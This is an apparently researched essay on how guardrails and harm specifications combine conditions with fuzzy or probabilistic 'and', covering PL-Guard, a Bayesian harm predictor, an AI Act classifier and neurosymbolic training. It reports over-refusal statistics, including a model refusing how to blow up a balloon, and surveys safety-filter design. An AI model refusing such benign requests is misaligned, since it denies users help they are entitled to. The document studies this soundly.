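*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that uses probabilities in this way. Before deployment, a language model or a person translates a written policy into predicates, such as "the request asks for practical help with wrongdoing", and rules that join them. Under one rule, a reply is unsafe if the request asks for help with weapons and the reply gives steps. For each conversation, a language model answers "True" or "False" for every predicate, and PL-Guard divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of the two answers. ProbLog, a logic programming language whose facts have probabilities, then uses these numbers to compute the probability of each rule's conclusion.

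ProbLog treats separate facts as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities of the two predicates in a rule. But it also accounts for facts that rules share. Suppose "the request is about weapons", "the reply gives details" and "the reply gives steps" each have probability 0.5. The rules "weapons and details" and "weapons and steps" have probability 0.25 each. The product "or" would combine these into 0.4375. ProbLog gives the correct 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, because both rules depend on the same request being about weapons.

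One of the published examples shows how much the independence assumption can matter. A user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the underlying model refused. The grader gave probability 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Assuming independence, the probability of an unjustified refusal was 0.539, just over the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard recommended answering. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621 (the Fréchet bounds), so with enough negative dependence the refusal would have stood.

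In another example, dependence made no difference. A user asked how to get another person's official record, and PL-Guard let through a reply that explained which office to approach. The benchmark counts the reply as unsafe, though Chatterji and colleagues think it is arguably fine. The grader had put the probability of a harmful request at 0.060 and of a harmful reply at 0.107, so no form of dependence could have raised the probability of both above 0.060. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the failure to the grading and suggest adding predicates for third-party records and authorisation.

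PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule instead of combining rules with ProbLog's probabilistic "or". The most detailed policies contain many rules, and ProbLog's "or" would let many weak ones add up to a high overall score. With eight unsafe-reply rules at 0.3 each, the strongest is 0.3 and the filter takes no action, while treating the rules as independent would give 0.94. The rules overlap a lot, so 0.94 would be too high. But the strongest rule's score is the lowest the probability of a violation can be, so relying on it is optimistic for a safety filter.

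Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A separate language model judged the final replies. Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that got harmful help, and over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the system refused or needlessly limited.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 22.0% | 2.0% |
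| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard reduced unsafe replies from 12 to 1 but raised unjustified refusals from 13 to 36. A policy with 4 predicates allowed 2.0% unsafe compliance. One with 16 did better, but increasing the number to 24 changed neither error rate. The test covered one underlying model, and Chatterji and colleagues note that the grader's probabilities are uncalibrated. They didn't try another rule for "and", so the results don't show whether treating the numbers as probabilities helped.

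An earlier guardrail, *R²-Guard* (2024), avoids the independence assumption. It uses a Markov logic network, in which weighted rules link categories such as "self-harm" to the target "unsafe". The weights define a joint distribution over all combinations of categories, and the system sums over these combinations to get the probability of "unsafe".

### A harmful event that the designers specify

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose replacing degrees of harm with the probability of one harmful event, H. The designers describe H in ordinary language, and it either happens or doesn't. A predictor, trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset), estimates p, the probability of H. A guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise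 the estimated log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more.

"Harmful" is still vague, but the vagueness is now part of the predictor's uncertainty about what H means. Bengio and colleagues require that the predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify it. Suppose H is "the user suffers serious harm", and the predictor gives probability 0.3 to a reading on which fainting counts as serious. If the chatbot sends the wedding reply, H has probability 0.05 on that reading and 0.001 on the stricter one, for a weighted average of 0.0157. If the system withholds the reply, H has probability 0.001 on both. Releasing the reply therefore makes the odds of H about sixteen times higher. If the predictor had given the stricter reading probability 1, the odds would not have increased. This is close to a measure over precisifications, with the weights coming from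 training data instead of a philosophical account of meaning.

The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, not the probability of H itself. A predictor is dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers choose. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, so it excludes harms that the available data give no reason to expect.

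Bengio and colleagues' argument that the first factor is small depends on how errors are related. In their example, a guardrail protects 100 users of a mental-health chatbot and must misjudge 100 critical turns for each of them before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as a heuristic and say that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be as high as 0.01 (the Fréchet upper bound), since the same 1% of predictors could make every error. One shared misunderstanding, such as failing to recognise dependence on the chatbot as a harm, could produce many of the errors together, so the strength of the argument depends on how rare such misunderstandings are.

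They also warn that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk, so limiting the risk of each answer doesn't by itself limit the risk of the whole deployment. The union bound is one way to divide a total risk limit among the answers. If each of 1,000 answers causes H with probability at most 0.00001, the probability that any of them does is at most 0.01.

### Vagueness is not uncertainty

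A fuzzy logician can answer that none of this concerns vagueness. Dubois and Prade distinguish partial truth from uncertainty, which implies that the Fréchet bounds apply only to uncertainty. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez give the example of a pile of twigs on a forest floor already covered in twigs. People can know exactly where every twig lies and still disagree about which ones belong to the pile. If a twig belongs to the pile to degree 0.5, there is no hidden fact whose probability is 0.5, so there are no cases whose overlap we could count.

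The specifier is free to choose a t-norm when the facts are known and the degree measures partial truth, as with a conversation that is partly about medicine. Speakers' judgements give the fuzzy logician some support, since many people accepted "tall and not tall", while a measure over precisifications (ways of making "tall" precise) gives that phrase degree 0.

The answer doesn't help with a number like PL-Guard's, which expresses a language model's confidence that "True" is correct, or with an estimated chance of injury. If the number is a share of reviewers or of defensible definitions, the case is vague, but the Fréchet bounds still hold because the number is a proportion. The fuzzy logician can only object that such a share is the wrong thing to measure.

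Some specifications need both degrees and probabilities. Suppose a sales pitch for a supplement is "not manipulative" to degree 0.5, with all the relevant facts known, and the supplement has a 0.5 probability of being contaminated. The pitch is "not harmful" to degree 0 if the supplement is contaminated and to degree 1 if it isn't. Putting 0.5 and 0.5 into the Gödel rule gives 0.5. But "not manipulative and not harmful" has degree 0 if the supplement is contaminated and 0.5 if it isn't, which averages to 0.25. The specifier should therefore apply the t-norm to each possible outcome before averaging over the probabilities.

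## Does the choice of connective change results in systems that have been built?

The most direct evidence comes from Laabs, who ran one classifier three times on the same 1,035 cases and changed only the rule for "and". Each case describes an AI system, which the classifier labels as prohibited, high risk, limited risk or minimal risk under the European Union's AI Act.

The classifier has 14 rules, each with conditions that must all hold. For example, the employment rule makes a system high-risk if it operates in an employment context, affects recruitment or promotion, and makes automated decisions. Each system description has a score from 0 to 1 for each condition. The classifier combines the scores with a t-norm, and the rule fires if the result exceeds 0.5. If several rules fire, the classifier assigns the most severe category, and if none fires, it assigns minimal risk.

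In 630 clear cases, every score is above 0.80 or below 0.12. In 325 marginal cases, at least one score lies between 0.12 and 0.65. The other 80 are borderline cases, on which experts could reasonably disagree. In the table, a false positive is a system that the classifier rated too risky, and a false negative is one it rated not risky enough.

| Rule for "and" | Accuracy, all cases | Clear | Marginal | Borderline | False positives | False negatives |
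|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 84.5% | 100% | 54.5% | 85% | 8 | 152 |
| Product | 81.2% | 99.5% | 56.9% | 35% | 0 | 195 |
| Łukasiewicz | 78.5% | 96.3% | 56.9% | 25% | 0 | 223 |

One borderline case, a traffic-management system with an emergency override, scores 0.93 for "critical infrastructure", 0.88 for "safety component" and 0.61 for "autonomous decision". Laabs labelled it high-risk. The Gödel rule gives 0.61, which is above the threshold of 0.5 and matches the label. The product rule gives 0.93 × 0.88 × 0.61 = 0.499, which misses the threshold by less than 0.001. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.93 + 0.88 + 0.61 − 2 = 0.42. If the "autonomous decision" score were 0.62, the product rule would also match the label, but the Łukasiewicz rule would need a score above 0.69.

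The Łukasiewicz rule also got 23 of the clear cases wrong. For example, three conditions at 0.82 each are all clearly present, but their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.54, so the rule gives 0.46. The product rule gives 0.55. The published percentages imply that 20 of the 28 cases that the product rule got right and the Łukasiewicz rule got wrong were clear cases.

### How much the comparison can support

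The Gödel rule leads only because of the 80 borderline cases. Without them, the product rule would have led slightly, with 85.0% against 84.5% for Gödel and 82.9% for Łukasiewicz. The labels are also least reliable in those 80 cases. Laabs, an engineer and a certified practitioner in the Act, assigned all the labels himself without legal review, and he curated the scores instead of extracting them from real documentation. Someone who scores "autonomous decision" at 0.61 and labels the system high-risk has in effect decided that 0.61 is enough, and the Gödel rule is bound to give the same result. Laabs acknowledges these limits and plans to have two lawyers label about 150 of the cases. He also reports that the differences between the rules are statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for labels and scores that come from one person.

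The single threshold is another limit. For three conditions with equal scores to have a combined score above 0.5, each must score above 0.5 under the Gödel rule, 0.79 under the product rule and 0.83 under the Łukasiewicz rule. Some of the gap may therefore disappear if each rule gets its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, all three rules would class the traffic system as high-risk. They would still classify another borderline case differently: software that monitors exams for a human grader, which scores 0.92, 0.58 and 0.63 on its conditions. Its combined score is 0.58 under the Gödel rule, 0.34 under the product rule and 0.13 under the Łukasiewicz rule. Laabs has not yet published results for other thresholds.

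It is also unclear what the scores measure. Laabs insists that the Act is binary, so the scores express uncertainty about facts, such as whether the documentation shows that a system operates autonomously, and not how far a system satisfies a legal condition. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the Fréchet bounds put the chance that the traffic system meets all three conditions between 0.42 and 0.61, so we can't tell from the scores whether it is more likely than not to be high-risk.

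But Laabs defends the high-risk label by saying that the traffic system runs autonomously the vast majority of the time despite the override. That is a reason to call it mostly autonomous, which is a matter of degree, not uncertainty about the facts. He argues similarly about the exam software, whose flags feed into the grade although a human assigns it. The two cases he uses to support the Gödel rule therefore seem to rest on partial truth, which he says the scores don't measure.

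Laabs describes the absence of false positives under the product and Łukasiewicz rules as the conservative stance expected of a regulatory system. That stance is conservative about imposing duties on companies, but for the public the worse error is to miss a risky system, and the Łukasiewicz rule did so 71 more times than the Gödel rule. A stricter "and" makes the filter more lenient because fewer cases meet the combined condition, as in a content policy that forbids a combination of faults.

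No t-norm could have removed most of the errors. The Gödel rule is the most lenient t-norm, so the 152 systems it rated too low at this threshold would be rated too low by any other. Laabs traces many of these misses to systems that advise a human who makes the decision. Their scores for "automated decision" run from 0.14 to 0.38, and in labelling them he weighed considerations that the rules leave out. He concludes that completing the set of rules matters more than choosing the t-norm, and the counts support this. He expects that a classifier with a separately chosen t-norm for each legal rule would do better than one using any single t-norm, but he hasn't tested this.

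### A care robot and a patient who refuses medicine

Dyoub and Lisi apply fuzzy rules to harm more directly. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient, who refuses to take it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10 and converts the ratings into degrees for statements such as "severity is high". Its rules use these degrees to derive a degree for each level of risk of physical harm, and then use the risk degrees to derive a degree for each action. "And" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum, and each rule multiplies the result by a certainty factor for how much the experts trust the rule.

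Dyoub and Lisi check the rules by turning them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars stand for rules. A circle has a token if its statement holds, and a bar passes tokens to its conclusion once all its conditions have them. Following the tokens from each starting point produces a graph of the situations the rules can reach. A loop in the graph reveals circular reasoning, and a condition that no rule can supply reveals a gap. The graph also shows contradictions and redundant rules.

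In the worked example, this check assigns each statement 0 or 1, so it does not bound any degree and would give the same result with any t-norm.

Degrees do matter in the next step, where Dyoub and Lisi compare the model with what medical experts expect. The comparison first showed that the model had left out the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine. After adding them, Dyoub and Lisi computed degrees for two test patients. The first patient's severity is high to degree 0.9 and mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, and the experts want the risk to be high to a degree above 0.7. The model uses the minimum for "and" and gives min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes. The product rule would give 0.648 and the Łukasiewicz rule 0.63, so the model would fail with either.

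Monotonicity extends this calculation from one patient to every patient whose severity is high to at least 0.9 and whose condition is bad to at least 0.8. All of them must get a risk of at least 0.72. Dyoub and Lisi don't state this bound, although it takes one line to prove.

For the second patient, the experts want "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi compute 0.64. Their calculation omits the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8, and including it lowers the result to 0.51. With that factor, no patient could meet the requirement. The model's degree for "low risk" never exceeds 0.8 and its degree for "medium risk" never exceeds 0.7, so "try again later" can never exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Proving this upper bound would have shown the designers that their requirement was impossible to meet, which the search for loops and gaps could not reveal.

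The model covers one simple case, and only the risk module exists as a working program. Assadi and Inverardi surveyed the field for their own care robot and write that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored".

### Training a network with a fuzzy "and"

Engineers also use t-norms to train neural networks. They turn a logical requirement into a loss, for instance 1 minus its degree, and add it to the ordinary loss that measures wrong answers. A logic used this way is called a differentiable logic. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so the slope of the t-norm matters as much as its value.

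The wedding reply is "not manipulative" to degree 0.7 and "not harmful" to degree 0.6. Under the Gödel rule, raising the harm clause by 0.01 raises the compound by 0.01, and raising the manipulation clause does nothing. Under the product rule, the same changes raise the compound by 0.007 and 0.006 respectively. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, each raises it by 0.01. If the clauses were at 0.5 and 0.4, the Łukasiewicz rule would give 0, and a small improvement to either clause would leave it at 0, so training would get no signal from the replies that need the most improvement.

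Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, measured the effect of the choice of t-norm on a task called MNIST Addition. A network sees two handwritten digits but is told only their sum. Logical rules connect the digits to the sum, such as "the sum is 5 if the first digit is 2 and the second is 3". The t-norm computes the degree of each condition, and the matching "or" combines the degrees for all pairs with the same sum. After training, the network recognised single digits with 91.7% accuracy under the product rule, 87.5% under the Łukasiewicz rule and 82.9% under the Gödel rule.

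Takemura and Inoue explain the Gödel result by its gradient, which reaches only the clause with the smallest value. The product rule's gradient can also shrink when the other clauses are near 0, but this rarely happened because these rules have short conditions and the training data are plentiful. Programming details also affected the results in their table. Computing the product through logarithms is mathematically the same operation but gave 90.5%, and a second version of the Łukasiewicz rule gave 88.5%. The gap between the product and Gödel rules is much larger than these differences, but the gap between the product and Łukasiewicz rules is less secure.

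### Why no "and" has every good property

An "and" is idempotent if repeating a clause changes nothing, and shadow-lifting if improving any clause improves the compound. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) that no associative operation, and therefore no t-norm, is both. They define shadow-lifting as the compound having a positive slope in each clause at points where all the clauses are equal. They were designing rewards for systems that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements that unfold over time.

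An "and" that is idempotent, smooth and treats its clauses alike cannot also be associative. If two clauses have equal degree a, idempotence means that raising both by a tiny amount ε raises the compound by ε. Because the operation is smooth and treats its clauses alike, raising only one of them raises the compound by ε/2. Now suppose three clauses have degree a and we raise only the third by ε. If we group them as (first and second) and third, the bracket stays at a and the compound rises by ε/2. If we group them as first and (second and third), the bracket rises by ε/2 and the compound rises by half of that, ε/4. An associative "and" would give the same result for both groupings. The minimum can be associative only because it isn't smooth where the clauses are equal. Raising one of two equal clauses doesn't raise the minimum at all.

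Every designer therefore has to give up some property. The product rule isn't idempotent. The average is idempotent and shadow-lifting, but its result depends on how the clauses are grouped. With clauses at 0.4, 1 and 1, averaging the first two and then averaging that result with the third gives 0.85, while averaging the last two and then averaging that result with the first gives 0.7. So if a policy used averages, moving a clause to another chapter could change a reply's degree.

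*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* gives up idempotence by a small, adjustable amount. Its logic, QLL, replaces the scale from 0 to 1 with the whole number line, on which lower values are truer, as with a loss. For clauses with values a and b, the "and" that it uses in training is

(1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

a smooth version of the maximum, which on this scale picks out the worst clause. The designer chooses p. With p = 5, joining a clause to itself adds only (log 2)/5, or about 0.14. If one clause has value 1 and the other 0, the first gets 99.3% of the gradient and the second gets 0.7%. The worst clause dominates, but the other never drops out entirely.

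### What the verified results show

In the QLL experiments, small image classifiers were trained with several logics, and the verifier Marabou was then used to try to prove that each classifier obeyed its rule, by searching for violations around each test image. One rule, classification robustness, requires that the correct digit keep the highest score when every pixel changes by up to 0.2. The other two concern photographs of dice. "Not both" forbids the network to report two opposite faces of a die as visible, and "exactly one" requires it to report one face from each opposite pair. The table shows the average percentage of images over five training runs, using p = 5 for QLL.

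| Trained with | Digits that survived an attack using the same logic | Digits proved robust | Dice proved "not both" | Dice proved "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | n/a | 0 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0 | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 14.7 |

The choice among the three t-norms made almost no difference. None of them produced a proof of robustness for the digits, and on the dice they did no better than training without a rule. The QLL figures vary a lot between runs (the 46.0 has a standard deviation of 23.2), and Marabou gave no result within 30 seconds on another 30% of the digits. The gap on "not both" is still too large to be due to chance.

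The first column explains part of the failure. During training, an attack follows the slope of the loss to look for a small change to the image that breaks the rule. A fuzzy degree can't rise above 1, so once the rule holds, the loss is flat, the attack has no direction to follow, and the image looks safe. When the researchers attacked the same networks with QLL's loss instead, only 0.2% to 0.3% of the digits survived.

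The rule "not both" has the same form as "never both harmful and manipulative". On this rule, the networks trained with the Gödel and Łukasiewicz connectives match the baseline, which was not trained on the rule, to the decimal in both ordinary accuracy and the share of proofs. This suggests that the logical loss had no effect on training. With the Łukasiewicz connective, this can happen because a network that reports two opposite faces to degree 0.5 each counts as satisfying the rule completely, so there is nothing left to learn. The connective lets through a reply with both faults to degree 0.5 in the same way.

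In these experiments, the t-norm affects only the training loss, and thereby the trained network. Marabou then checks a yes-or-no condition on that network, such as "the correct digit has the highest score", without computing a t-norm. The zeros in the table therefore mean that those networks are easy to fool, not that a bound on a Gödel degree is harder to prove or less meaningful. The researchers also have no theorem that connects a low loss with a satisfied rule, which they name as the main gap in their theory.

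It isn't clear that QLL's "and" explains its better results either. The product rule is shadow-lifting away from the ends of the scale and did as badly as the others, and the shadow-lifting logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas also produced no proofs of robustness, though the researchers see their results as confirming that shadow-lifting matters. Another experiment used a rule with no "and" or "or", requiring the correct digit's score to stay above a fixed value. QLL and the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, which both use the whole number line, each reached 93.4% verified, while DL2, which uses a scale that stops at 0 once a rule holds, reached 24.2%. At least part of the advantage must then come from the scale, and the researchers say they can't yet separate the two effects.

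A specifier can therefore use different rules for training and verification. A developer could train a chatbot with the product rule, so that every clause gets a training signal, and then publish a bound under the Gödel rule, which never gives a conjunction a lower degree than the product rule does.

The Łukasiewicz rule is attractive for verification for a different reason. Leuştean and Macovei (2025), in *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, build on the result that certain neural networks, whose units cut off their output at 0 and 1, are formulas of Łukasiewicz logic with fractional coefficients. If a grader is such a network, the grader and the "and" that joins its clauses form a single formula. Leuştean and Macovei describe training as a series of logical deductions and certify their training program in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The certificate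 shows that the program carries out the training steps correctly, but it does not limit the degrees that the trained network returns.

### Satisfying the rule without learning the concept

A network can also satisfy a rule by making its condition false. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 from a training set and gave the network a rule instead, that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. With Semantic Loss, an existing training method, the network never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it always satisfied the rule but recognised none of the sixes. With Logic Tensor Networks, a method that uses fuzzy logic, the network did not classify the upside-down 6 as a 9 in 99.6% of cases, and it recognised 7.8% of the sixes.

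Neither fuzzy logic nor the Łukasiewicz rule makes this inevitable. Takemura and Inoue's method combines the conditions of a rule with the Łukasiewicz t-norm, and it recognised 92.3% of the sixes. DeepProbLog, which uses probabilities, recognised none. When Takemura and Inoue hid the nines instead of the sixes, their method recognised only 65.6% of the nines.

A team training a grader for harm could run into the same problem if it has few labelled examples of manipulation and adds the rule "if a reply shames the user, it is manipulative". A grader that never detects shaming satisfies this rule perfectly, so any bound on the rule's degree would be true but useless for judging whether the grader detects manipulation.

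Another of their experiments trained networks on only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can get all four right while reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. Clauses in a harm specification are even easier to confuse, because every t-norm is commutative. If reviewers only mark whether a whole reply is "not manipulative and not harmful", a grader that swaps the meanings of the two words can match every label. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training sums raised digit accuracy from 41.1% to 97.4% for NeurASP and from 41.1% to 68.3% for Takemura and Inoue's own method. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1% whatever sums were added. For harm, the equivalent of adding sums is to have reviewers label some of the clauses separately.

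### Tests on harm itself

Published comparisons of the three rules on harm or manipulation are hard to find, and there may be none. The commercial filters in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* use a single risk score, so they have no "and" to vary. *FlexGuard* (2026) comes closer because it scores harm on a continuous scale and reports the average and worst results of moderation systems across three levels of strictness, but it also gives harmfulness a single overall score.

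Some of the evidence from other fields should carry over to harm specifications. The arithmetic is the same for any predicate, so a content rule with three conditions at moderate degrees will give different results under different t-norms, as the traffic system did. The flat regions of the Gödel and Łukasiewicz t-norms will also affect any network that learns from them, whatever its clauses describe.

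The accuracy figures are harder to apply to harm. A handwritten 6 is fully a 6, so an intermediate degree only means that the network hasn't finished learning. The wedding reply, however, may be harmful to degree 0.4 no matter how much anyone learns about it. A loss of 1 minus the degree treats that 0.4 as an error to remove. This is sensible when training the chatbot, which can write a better reply, but it would teach the grader to score the existing reply as harmless. The verified results also rely on small changes to pixels, which have no natural counterpart in text, and on networks far smaller than any chatbot.

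Researchers could compare the t-norms with little effort, using reviewers' ratings of the clauses and of the whole policy. They would choose a separate threshold for each t-norm on half the replies and test it on the other half. Most of the replies would need to be contested ones, because in Laabs's study the Gödel and Łukasiewicz rules differed in only 79 of the 1,035 cases, with one rule right and the other wrong.
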